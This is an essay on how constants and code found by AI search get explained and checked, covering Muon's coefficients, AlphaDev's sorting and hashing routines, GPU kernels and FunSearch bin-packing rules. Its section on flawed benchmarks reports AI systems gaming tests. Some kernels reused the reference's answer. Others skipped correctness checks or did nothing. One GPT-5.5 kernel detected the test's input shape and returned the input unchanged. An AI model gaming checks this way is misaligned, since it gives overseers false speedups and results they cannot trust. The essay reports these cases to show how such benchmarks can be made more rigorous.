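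Muon works on weights arranged in a matrix, and so the proposed change to them is a matrix as well. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon tries to bring them all to about 1 without changing the directions, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. Calculating the singular values exactly is slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that none of them exceeds 1, then repeats this step five times:

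$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^{\top})X + c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. It has the same effect as replacing each singular value s with

$$p(s) = as + bs^3 + cs^5$$

Anyone can derive the coefficients of the classical version of this method, called Newton–Schulz. It leaves out the last term. To keep 1 at 1 and move nearby values quickly towards it, p must have the value 1 and a slope of zero there. This gives a + b = 1 and a + 3b = 0, so a is 1.5 and b is −0.5. The same numbers appear in the last line of the *Quake* code because that line is the Newton step for $1/\sqrt{x}$, and Newton–Schulz is the same step with x = 1.

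Jordan's coefficients don't meet the first requirement. They add up to 0.701, so a singular value that is already 1 moves away from it. Over five steps it goes

$$1 \to 0.701 \to 1.114 \to 0.721 \to 1.090 \to 0.696$$

The polynomial leaves one value in this range unchanged, about 0.868. But its slope there is −1.58, so a value slightly to one side lands further away on the other side, and the process doesn't settle there either.

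The benefit is at the other end of the scale. When s is tiny, the terms with $s^3$ and $s^5$ hardly matter and each step multiplies s by a. The bigger a is, the faster small singular values grow:

| Coefficients | Value at 1 | 0.001 after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 2, −1.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 3.4445, −4.7750, 2.0315 | 0.701 | 0.47 |

*What's Muon?*, an article on the optimizer's design, says that Jordan found the coefficients by gradient descent with a preference for steep curves. According to a comment in Muon's source code, which is reproduced in NequIP, a package for modelling atoms, it helped to keep increasing the slope at zero even beyond the point where the process stopped converging to 1. The comment puts the resulting singular values at roughly 0.5 to 1.5 and adds that this "turns out not to hurt model performance at all". In exact arithmetic, the polynomial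 gives a narrower range, keeping any singular value that has grown past 0.69 between 0.68 and 1.21. Some singular values are too small to reach 0.69 in five steps, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) identifies these as the method's main limitation.

So a reader can work out what the three numbers do and why a is large, but that doesn't explain their exact values. *The Polar Express* (Amsel and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with numbers that follow from a stated goal. At each step, its method takes the range in which the singular values can lie and calculates the polynomial whose worst result in that range is closest to 1, so the coefficients change from step to step. In the version that *On MUON optimization* (2026) gives, a is 8.16 in the first step and 2.35 in the fifth, and the five steps together multiply a tiny singular value by almost 1,000, about twice as much as Jordan's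 coefficients do. The user has to estimate the smallest singular value in advance, and a guess that is far too low slows the method down.

Amsel and colleagues trained networks with each set of coefficients, and with the older optimizer AdamW, at the best learning rate they found for each. The final losses, for which lower is better, were 3.588 for Polar Express, 3.639 for Jordan's coefficients and 4.197 for AdamW. Jordan's coefficients therefore already gave Muon most of its advantage over AdamW. Huang (2026), in *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?*, found even smaller differences between coefficients. A small GPT-2 model reached nearly the same final loss with Jordan's coefficients, a shortened Polar Express, a less compute-intensive method using only cubic polynomials, or an exact calculation. *FIRE* (2026), which applies the same kind of step to reset a network's weights rather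 than to train it, uses 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for accuracy but reports no significant difference in results with Jordan's coefficients.

Huang's result with the exact calculation raises doubts about any derivation that starts from the goal of bringing every singular value to 1. Polar Express explains its coefficients as the best way to reach that goal in a few steps, but if reaching it exactly doesn't produce a better network, the goal is only a rough guide to what makes training work well. Proofs about the optimizer as a whole don't single out Jordan's coefficients either. *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (2026) proves results that cover the classical, Jordan and Polar Express coefficients alike. For both Jordan's coefficients and those of Polar Express, $a + bs^2 + cs^4$ is positive for every s, so no step can reverse a direction. For Jordan's, this follows because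 $b^2$ (about 22.8) is less than $4ac$ (about 28.0). A programmer could use this condition to reject a bad set of coefficients, but a great many other sets would pass.

*IFNSO* (2026) lists further replacements, including coefficients learned separately for each step. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, still gives Jordan's three numbers as the default.

### Hash functions and the limits of a test suite

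A hash function turns a key, such as a piece of text, into a number that looks random. A hash table uses the number to decide where to store the key, and slows down if too many keys collide, meaning that they get the same number. No particular key has a right answer, so a programmer can't derive a hash function's constants from the outputs it should give. Mankowitz and colleagues mention hashing only as a possible further use of AlphaDev, and note that correctness would then depend on the number of collisions.

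MurmurHash3, a popular hash function, ends its 32-bit version with these steps:

```
h = h XOR (h shifted right by 16)
h = h * 0x85EBCA6B
h = h XOR (h shifted right by 13)
h = h * 0xC2B2AE35
h = h XOR (h shifted right by 16)
```

A reader can prove that this code never turns two different values of h into the same value. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Each XOR line leaves the top bits of h unchanged, and one can work back from those to the rest. Multiplying by an odd number in 32 bits is also reversible. But this proof works for any two odd multipliers, including 1, which would mix the bits very badly. Austin Appleby, who designed the function, found the two multipliers used here by simulated annealing, a search by random changes much like STOKE's. The evidence for them is that, when measured, changing one bit of the input changes each bit of the output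 very nearly half the time.

AlphaDev's hashing code went into Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library. It handles keys of 9 to 16 bytes, replacing the old code's two multiplications with one multiplication and a rotation, which shifts a number's bits and puts those that fall off one end back at the other. DeepMind reported a 30% speedup for these keys. The expert who called AlphaDev's results incomprehensible had also reviewed this code, and said the team accepted it because it spread keys well on real workloads and "almost passed" SMHasher, a standard suite of statistical tests for hash functions. The team considered this good enough to try in production, and never had to withdraw the code.

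Critics in the same online discussion objected that a suite like SMHasher tests only for common weaknesses. A search that trains on those tests will find a function that passes them, but the function may still handle untested keys badly. One critic was suspicious of the function's rotation by 53 places. Since 53 bits is six bytes plus five bits, a rotation by 5 would mix the bits within each byte in the same way. If 53 worked much better, the critic argued, the function's quality would depend on the order of the characters in the keys, a sign that the search had fitted it to a particular kind of text. Another participant suggested that moving high bits into low positions might help. Neither had a derivation to support their view, but comparing the two rotations on varied keys would test the critic's suspicion.

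The critics wanted a function with a proof, and a simple one exists. Choose a prime p larger than any key, then pick a and b at random, with a not zero, and let

$$h(x) = (ax + b) \bmod p$$

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. For two different keys x and y, the hashes differ by a(x − y) mod p. As a runs from 1 to p − 1, this difference takes every value from 1 to p − 1 exactly once. It follows that if the table has k slots and the program picks one by taking h(x) mod k, any two keys share a slot with a probability of at most 1/k. The constants in this function are as arbitrary as AlphaDev's, but nobody needs to explain the particular values, because the proof is about choosing them at random. It holds for any pair of keys, as long as whoever supplies the keys doesn't know a and b.

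Defenders of the change replied that an ordinary hash table may not need this. Every lookup has to compute a hash, while collisions affect only some lookups, so a slightly worse function can still save time overall if it is faster. They argued that only measurements on realistic data can settle whether it does. (Cryptography is much less forgiving, and an unexplained constant there can raise the suspicion that someone has hidden a weakness in it.)

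The reply assumes that nobody is choosing keys to cause collisions. If a web server stores names from strangers, an attacker who knows a set of colliding names can send thousands of them and slow the server drastically. The Rust programming language uses a more collision-resistant hash function by default for this reason. Google's production results show how AlphaDev's function behaves on Google's own workloads, so a programmer elsewhere who wants to rely on them has to know where the new program's keys will come from.

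## Establishing whether the code is fast, and why

AlphaDev's three-element routine has 17 instructions, one fewer than the sorting network it replaced. Anyone can confirm the count, but whether the shorter routine is faster depends on the processor, so somebody has to time it. Even then, a difference of a few percent may have nothing to do with the code being tested.

### Why shorter code may not be faster

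A modern processor can start several instructions in the same clock cycle, as long as none of them uses another's result. In one of Neri's tests, on a 4.9 GHz Intel chip, AlphaDev's routine took 0.82 nanoseconds on average, or about four cycles for 17 instructions. The running time therefore depends less on the number of instructions than on the longest chain in which each instruction uses the result of the one before. Removing an instruction outside that chain may not make the code any faster.

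Some instructions also take almost no time to execute. A processor has more physical registers than programs have names for, and it keeps a table of which name currently refers to which register. It can often carry out a copy by changing an entry in this table, a technique called register renaming. Ullrich and Hack note that such copies don't occupy the processor's calculating units, though they still have to be decoded and take up space in the instruction cache. The instruction that AlphaDev saved is one of these copies.

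Other instructions are slow. When the processor guesses a branch wrong, it typically loses 10 to 20 cycles, several times as long as the whole three-element routine takes. Reading a number takes a few cycles if it is in the nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) but can take hundreds if it is in main memory. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried AlphaDev on a competitive programming problem. Its 29-instruction program was faster than a 13-instruction program written by a human because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

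When code has loops, the instruction count can mean the number written or the number executed. Neri's 14-instruction routine runs its loop once or twice, executing 10 instructions if the largest number is already in third place and 20 if it isn't. For most random inputs, it therefore executes more instructions than AlphaDev's routine. The proof that 17 instructions is the minimum doesn't cover code with loops or address speed.

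Mankowitz and colleagues checked how well length predicts time by generating correct sorting programs of various lengths and timing them. These are the correlations between the two:

| Numbers to sort | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly this many | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| up to this many | 0.65 | −0.02 | −0.68 | – | – |

The programs in the first row have no branches and use the same few kinds of instruction, so each extra instruction adds a similar amount of time. Those in the second row branch on the length of the list. For lists of up to four numbers, program length did not predict running time, and for lists of up to five, longer programs tended to be faster. The researchers concluded that a search for programs like these should reward measured speed instead of short code.

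### 5,602 programs of the same length

Even without branches, programs of equal length can take very different times. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of the shortest three-element programs that their search had accepted, along with several other routines, on random numbers between −10,000 and 10,000. The instruction counts here include loads and stores:

| Program | Instructions | Time (ms) | Rank |
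|---|---|---|---|
| fastest from the search | 17 | 5.8 | 1 |
| ordinary swaps, compiled without branches | 18 | 6.6 | 928 |
| AlphaDev | 17 | 6.7 | 1,494 |
| Neri's C++ version | 18 | 7.1 | 4,483 |
| slowest from the search | 17 | 10.9 | 5,614 |
| swaps with branches | 23 | 27.7 | 5,618 |

AlphaDev's program is not as slow as its rank suggests, because most of the programs took between 5.8 and 7.1 ms and a tenth of a millisecond can move a program hundreds of places. Leaving out loads and stores, the slowest program has eight conditional moves and no copies, while the fastest has six conditional moves and two copies. This fits the account of renaming, since a conditional move must wait for a comparison and both values it chooses between. To pick promising four-element programs from more than two million, Ullrich and Hack looked at the longest chain of dependent instructions, counting a copy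 as 1, a comparison as 2 and a conditional move as 4.

The ranking changed when the routines ran inside complete sorting functions on lists of up to 20,000 numbers. AlphaDev's routine came 1,129th in quicksort and 2,113th in merge sort. An entry by Neri was fastest in merge sort, taking 1,220 ms against 1,297 ms for AlphaDev's. Its instruction counts match those of the 15-instruction routine that looks up each number's position in a table. Many processors can also compute a minimum or maximum directly, and an eight-instruction routine built this way took 4.57 ms in the stand-alone test, less than any of the 5,602 routines.

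### Taking the 70% apart

DeepMind announced that the new library routines were up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 elements. Mankowitz and colleagues' supplement gives results for three processors and three types of number. This table shows the change in running time, so a negative figure is an improvement:

| Processor and number type | 5 elements | 16 elements | 262,144 elements |
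|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | −70.9% | −9.1% | −1.0% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | −61.0% | −4.6% | −1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | −69.7% | −2.7% | no clear change |
| Intel Skylake, 64-bit integers | −71.0% | −6.0% | −1.3% |
| ARMv8, 64-bit integers | −59.1% | −4.3% | −0.5% |
| AMD Zen 2, 64-bit integers | −73.7% | −10.8% | −2.8% |
| Intel Skylake, floating point | −71.1% | +2.1% | +1.2% |
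| ARMv8, floating point | −59.2% | −3.8% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2, floating point | −78.6% | −9.7% | −0.8% |

The gain shrinks because a long sort spends most of its time splitting the list, and the new routines only help at the end. With 64-bit integers on the AMD chip, they save about 1.5 nanoseconds per element whether the list has 64 elements or 16,384. But longer lists need more rounds of splitting, so the total time per element rises from 18 to 48 nanoseconds, and the saving falls from 8% of the total to 3%.

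The library's old routines had branches and the new ones don't, so the 70% reflects both removing branches and, in some routines, eliminating a copy instruction. The four-element results help separate these effects because the new routine is an ordinary sorting network that doesn't use AlphaDev's trick. For 32-bit integers, its running time still fell by 64% on Skylake, 58% on ARM and 70% on AMD. The three-element routine does use the trick, and its time fell by slightly less: 55%, 51% and 60%. The five-element routine also improved by about 60% on ARM, where the trick saves no instruction.

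Ullrich and Hack's timings support the same conclusion. Replacing branching swaps with branch-free ones cut the time from 27.7 to 6.6 ms, though the branching version also worked directly on memory, so branches may not account for the whole difference. AlphaDev's routine, which has one fewer copy than the branch-free swaps, took 6.7 ms. So nearly all of the headline gain came from removing branches, which programmers already knew how to do, and these tests show no benefit from the saved copy.

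### What the rival tests compare

Neri's C++ version is the ordinary three-comparator network, written so that compilers produce conditional moves, and it compiles to 18 instructions. Neri drew 32,768 test cases at random from the 13 possible patterns of three numbers, timed this version and AlphaDev's routine on them, and subtracted the time needed to step through the cases. On an AMD Ryzen 7, the C++ version was 1.07 times as fast as AlphaDev's with Clang and 1.25 times as fast with gcc. On an Intel i7, it was 1.18 times as fast with Clang and 1.29 times with gcc.

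These results show that the shorter routine isn't always faster, but not why. The compiler could rearrange the C++ version to suit the code around it, but not AlphaDev's routine, which was tested as fixed assembly code. Using a newer version of Clang and a different AMD chip, Ullrich and Hack found AlphaDev's routine slightly faster than Neri's.

Justine tested a complete sorting function on an Intel i9. It sorted 255 megabytes a second with the small routines and 275 without them. The routines run only when a split happens to leave a piece of two to five numbers, and insertion sort, a simple method, handles the other pieces of up to 32. If all sizes up to 32 are equally likely, about 3% of the numbers end up in pieces small enough for the routines. The extra checks on the length of each piece may therefore explain more of the difference than the speed of the routines does.

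*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reported much larger gains for merge sort, which became 1.5 to 2 times as fast on random lists when it passed pieces of six to eight numbers to AlphaDev's routines. Quicksort gained almost nothing on random lists in most versions. However, the baseline merge sort keeps splitting until each piece contains a single number. The new version stops splitting earlier and also uses AlphaDev's routines, so the test can't separate the effects of these two changes. Measuring AlphaDev's contribution would require comparing its routines with ordinary sorting networks of the same sizes.

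### Measurement bias

Measurement bias occurs when an experiment's set-up favors one of the programs being compared. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, showed how easily this happens. They tested whether gcc's strongest optimization setting, O3, produces faster programs than the setting below it, O2. They varied two things that shouldn't matter: the order in which the compiled files are joined into a program, and the total size of the environment variables (text, such as the user's name, that the operating system passes to every program).

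For one benchmark, perlbench, the ratio of O2's time to O3's ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 depending only on the order of the files. For another, changing the size of the environment turned a 12% slowdown into a 9% speedup. Repeating the runs didn't expose the problem, because each set-up gave nearly the same result every time. The researchers found such effects on two processors and a simulated one, and with Intel's compiler as well as gcc. The median speedup in the research papers they surveyed was 10%, so bias of this size could hide a speedup like that or create a false one.

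Mankowitz and colleagues' timings of one-element lists provide an accidental check for bias. These lists need no sorting, so the new routines never run, yet the measured time for 32-bit integers changed by −7.1% on Skylake and +4.0% on ARM. The researchers attribute the slowdowns on one-element lists to noise, since the times are so short. But the reported p-values are 0.000, so random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the differences. The two set-ups probably differed in some consistent way. A low p-value is therefore weak support for a 1% gain on long lists. It is more reassuring that seven of the nine results for 262,144 elements show an improvement, since a bias in one set-up is unlikely to recur on other chips.

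Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring in many different set-ups and averaging the results. They measured perlbench in 484 set-ups, combining 22 file orders with 22 environment sizes, and found that O3 was faster by 0.7%, give or take 0.3%.

### Testing a claimed cause

An average over many set-ups can show that code is faster, but not why. To find out why, Mytkowicz and colleagues suggest changing only the suspected cause and checking that the result changes as expected. They suspected that a larger environment affected speed by shifting the stack, the area of memory that holds a program's local variables. So they fixed the stack's starting address and varied the environment's size again. The effect disappeared for every benchmark except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another area of memory. Fixing that area's address too removed most of the remaining effect.

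To find out how the shifted stack affected the processor, the researchers used hardware counters, which record events such as wrong guesses at branches. They compared the fastest and slowest set-ups for perlbench on 340 kinds of event. Forty-two counts differed by more than 25%. One of these, the number of times a read from memory had to wait (for example, for an earlier write), was ten times as high in one set-up as in the other. These waits are a plausible cause of the difference in speed, but the researchers couldn't confirm it because the processor couldn't report which reads had waited.

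A programmer could test the explanation of AlphaDev's 70% in the same way:

- Give the old routine lists that are already in order. The processor can then guess the branches correctly, so most of the new routine's advantage should disappear.
- Repeat the test on another processor. If the saved copy matters, the advantage over an ordinary branch-free network should be smaller on ARM, where there is no copy to save.
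- Count wrong guesses on random lists. The old routine should have many more than the new one.

Counter readings need interpretation, whether a person or a language model is using them. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to speed up code for graphics processors. The model did worse with raw counter readings than with no feedback, but much better when separate tools first turned the readings into advice. In *KEET*, Davis, Rydzy and colleagues (2026) found that explanations language-model agents wrote from such readings also improved later attempts to optimize the code.

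### Fast scores from flawed benchmarks

Language models now write many kernels for graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation in training and running AI. Programmers usually write these kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and compare their speed with PyTorch's. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that it said produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited the way the test used memory, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana AI then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that this had let some kernels "avoid checking for correctness".

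KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, had a weakness of this kind. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that it ran the correct reference code before the new kernel, so the kernel could reuse the reference's answer from memory. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's makers, lists kernels that do nothing at all among the common ways of cheating. Such a kernel is easy to read, and anyone who opens the file can see that it calculates nothing, but its scores show a correct answer and an enormous speedup.

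Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI later found kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times, as they reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). When they left out the flawed tasks, their new system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

More recent models have found other shortcuts. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the right answer was always the input. The kernel checked whether its input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It scored a 374× speedup. Zhang and colleagues caught shortcuts like this by also testing each kernel on inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

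The baseline had a bigger problem. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can switch this on with one line of code, but KernelBench had left it off. With this setting on and the extra tests in place, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On KernelBench's middle level of difficulty, the faster baseline alone reduced the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. The models in this test couldn't run or revise their code, so the result doesn't apply to agents that can.

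Agents do better, but the choice of baseline still matters. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that wrote kernels for attention, the central operation in most language models, on two generations of Nvidia GPU. The kernels were 1.10 times as fast as the fastest alternative for each task on one generation and 1.07 times as fast on the other. Nvidia's library, cuDNN, was the fastest alternative in 92 of 124 tests on the newer generation, so leaving it out would have made the agent's kernels look better.

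A real gain in a kernel may also make little difference to the program that uses it, as with AlphaDev's routines on long lists. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured how much of a model's running time such kernels could affect. In the recommendation system they studied, the share was 58.2%. AI-written kernels beat the existing code on 41.7% of the tasks they built from such systems, with a median speedup of 1.552. The projected saving for the whole system is the product of the share, the success rate and the time saved per success:

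$$0.582 \times 0.417 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.552}\right) = 0.086$$

This is about 8.6%. In the language models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, matrix multiplication and attention took 80 to 86% of the time, and people have already written highly optimized kernels for both. They estimate that replacing the rest would realistically gain about 1%.

### A kernel with a known reason for its speed

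Other agents have improved the attention kernels themselves. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked for seven days on an attention kernel for Nvidia's B200 GPU. It tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN's and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source kernel. Chen and colleagues traced several gains to particular changes by comparing each version with the one before.

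The largest of these came from removing a branch. An attention kernel works through a text in blocks and keeps a running total, which it has to rescale whenever it meets a new highest score. Version 19 checked at every block whether any thread in a group needed to rescale, and skipped the step if none did. The check was slow because the threads had to wait for one another. Version 20 always calculates the scaling factor and uses 1.0 where no rescaling is needed. Removing the branch also let the agent use a faster instruction for keeping memory operations in order.

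These two changes made the kernel 8.1% faster when every word can attend to every other word, but only 1.6% faster in causal attention, where each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. The explanation accounts for this difference, because causal attention has to mask out later words and the kernel still uses the old branch for blocks that need masking. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 8.1% came from removing the branch and how much from the faster memory instruction.

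A later gain came from sharing out registers differently. The GPU divides 2,048 units of register space among groups of threads called warps:

| Job | Warps | Units each, version 32 | Units each, version 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| calculating attention weights | 8 | 192 | 184 |
| rescaling the total | 4 | 80 | 88 |
| everything else | 4 | 48 | 56 |

Both versions use all 2,048 units. Measurements of version 32 had shown that the rescaling warps were running out of registers and moving values to slower memory, while the first group had registers it didn't need. Giving the rescaling warps eight more units each reduced this traffic and made the kernel 2.1% faster for attention without masking. The change produced no measurable gain for causal attention, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

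## Finding where a discovered heuristic stops working

Many useful programs have no clear standard of correctness, unlike a kernel, which fails if it returns wrong numbers, however fast it is. A program that assigns jobs to machines, for example, can only do so more or less well. Finding the best assignment usually takes too long, so the program uses a heuristic, a rule that tends to give good results but doesn't guarantee them. Nobody can prove a heuristic correct, because it has no exact specification. A reader has to find its scope instead, the range of inputs on which it does well.

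### Searching for programs with a language model

In December 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that has found many heuristics. The user supplies an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and scores it, and a skeleton, a complete program with one short function for the search to improve. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

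1. It picks two good functions from its store and puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1.
2. A language model writes version 2.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function on a set of test problems. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and combines the scores of the rest, for example by averaging them.
4. The new function goes into the store with its score.

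The store holds several separate populations of functions. FunSearch periodically empties the worse half of these populations and restarts each emptied one from a good function in one of the others. It favors short functions as well as high-scoring ones. The published results took about a million functions, written by a fairly small model that was not trained on the problems.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a "superoptimization agent" that runs the same loop with stronger models. The agent can edit whole files, hundreds of lines long and in any programming language, and improve several scores at once. It needs only thousands of attempts. Open-source versions soon followed, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published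 results on five of nine benchmarks. In all these systems the evaluator's scores determine which programs survive, so checking a heuristic's scope starts with the test problems the evaluator used.

### A packing worked by hand

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time and the program must place each before seeing the next. The first fit heuristic puts each item in the first bin with enough room, while best fit puts it in the fullest bin that can still take it.

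FunSearch's skeleton gives every bin with enough room a score and uses the one with the highest, or the first of these if there is a tie. The search only has to find the scoring function. For bins of capacity 150 and items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, the best function it found amounts to this table:

| Space left after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
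| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose items of 60, 75, 75 and 90 arrive in that order:

| Item | Best fit | FunSearch's threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | bin 1, leaving 90 | bin 1, leaving 90 |
| 75 | bin 1, leaving 15 | bin 2, leaving 75 |
| 75 | bin 2, leaving 75 | bin 2, leaving 0 |
| 90 | bin 3, leaving 60 | bin 1, leaving 0 |

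The rules first differ at the second item. Putting it in bin 1 would leave 15, which scores 0.97, while an empty bin scores 0.99. The threshold rule therefore opens bin 2 and later fills both bins exactly. But if the list had ended after two items, best fit would have used one bin and the threshold rule two.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, explain why the rule works. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with less than 20 left can't take another item. It makes sense to close a bin only if little space is wasted, and otherwise to leave enough room for a later item. This helps only if enough items are still to come. In their tests on lists of different lengths, best fit did better than the rule on average when the list had fewer than about 90 items.

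The explanation also shows that much of the table has no effect. Even the largest item leaves 50 units free in an empty bin, so an empty bin always scores 0.99, and a bin that scores from 0.9 to 0.98 can never be chosen. There is therefore no reason why 0.95 comes before 0.97. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the code can be removed.

### A cut-off that isn't in the code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues print another function for the same kind of list, which uses a formula in place of thresholds:

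```
score of each bin = 1000 - free * (free - item)
for the bin with the least free space:
    multiply its score by item
    subtract (free - item)^4 from it
```

Here `free` is the space in the bin before the item goes in. The researchers added a comment that the last line penalizes the fullest bin "if fit is not tight", without saying how tight it must be. We can find out by comparing the fullest bin with an empty one. For an item of 75, an empty bin scores 1000 − 150 × 75 = −10,250. These are the scores of the fullest bin if it would have 10 or 11 left:

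$$75\,(1000 - 85 \cdot 10) - 10^4 = 1{,}250, \qquad 75\,(1000 - 86 \cdot 11) - 11^4 = -10{,}591$$

The function accepts a gap of 10 but opens a new bin rather than leave a gap of 11. The largest gap it accepts is 13 for an item of size 30 and 9 for an item of size 100. It follows the same strategy as the threshold rule, but its cut-off changes with the item's size and appears nowhere in the code.

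### The original gains

Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the number needed. The OR datasets are standard benchmarks with item sizes from 20 to 100, and the lists get longer from OR1 to OR4. The other lists contain 5,000 to 100,000 items to be packed into bins of capacity 100. Their item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve similar to the distribution of job sizes in many real scheduling problems.

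| Dataset | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch found the threshold rule by testing on 20 lists of 120 items, like those in OR1. The rule's gains are larger on the longer lists, which is evidence that it works beyond the lengths in its training data and also fits Herrmann and Pallez's explanation. But the item sizes in every OR list come from the same range, and those in every Weibull list come from the same curve, so the results don't show how the rule performs with other sizes.

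### Twelve other datasets

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested this on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets, leaving out OR1 and OR2 because they were too close to the training data. They compared five hand-designed rules, including first fit and best fit, with five from language-model searches. Three came from FunSearch and two from *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which had judged its candidates on just five Weibull lists.

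Best fit came first overall and the threshold rule second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on all 12 datasets, including one whose item sizes came from a different Weibull distribution. It used 113.21% more bins than the lower bound on average, compared with 5.85% for best fit. But Sim and colleagues also ran it on lists like those it was trained on, and there they got almost the same excellent results as in the table above.

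The threshold rule probably did well because it acts almost like first fit, a fairly good rule, when capacities are large. Multiplying every size in the worked example by 10, including the capacity, gives the same problem in smaller units. Best fit makes the same choices as before, but the threshold rule doesn't. Putting the first 750 in bin 1 now leaves 150, which scores 0.99, the same as an empty bin. The rule takes bin 1 because it comes first, and ends up using three bins. Nine of the 12 datasets have capacities of at least 1,000, and gaps of 8 to 21 are rare in them.

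Sim and colleagues also tuned the constants in the FunSearch rules on new lists from the training distributions. Over all 12 datasets this changed the results by at most 2.5%, so poor constants don't explain the failures. On OR4, however, tuning raised the threshold rule's excess bins from 2.47% to 5.16%, making it worse than best fit. The original thresholds suit long lists of items sized from 20 to 100, and a fairly short round of tuning on five lists removed nearly all of their benefit.

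In a last experiment, the researchers searched for lists on which one rule beat all the others, with sizes again between 20 and 100. They found 100 such lists for each rule except the simplest. On lists where another rule was best, the fourth-power function came within 1% of that rule 28% of the time, more often than any other rule did, although it had done poorly overall on the 12 datasets. So it handles unusual orders of arrival as long as the sizes stay in the range it was trained on.

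### The Weibull rule, and a simpler one

The Weibull rule is short enough to give in full:

```
c = the largest free space in any bin
score = (free - c)^2 / item + free^2 / item^2 + free^2 / item^3
if free > item, change the sign of the score
from each score except the first, subtract the one before it
```

Before the last line, only a bin that fits the item exactly has a positive score. The last line then makes each bin's score depend on its neighbour in the list. This table shows what happens to an item of 50 when one used bin has 60 free, another has 80 free and the next bin is empty:

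| Free space, in list order | Before the last line | Final scores | The item goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5, −10.6, −4.1 | −33.5, 22.9, 6.5 | the bin with 80 free |
| 80, 60, 100 | −10.6, −33.5, −4.1 | −10.6, −22.9, 29.4 | the empty bin |

The bins are the same in both rows, and their order shows only which one the program opened first. The order doesn't affect where an item of 50 fits best, but it changes which bin the heuristic picks.

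*Ballad* (2026), a later paper on heuristic search that starts from this function, calls it a "handcrafted polynomial" and its last line a "smoothing pass". Both descriptions are misleading, because FunSearch found the formula and the last line spreads the scores in the table further apart.

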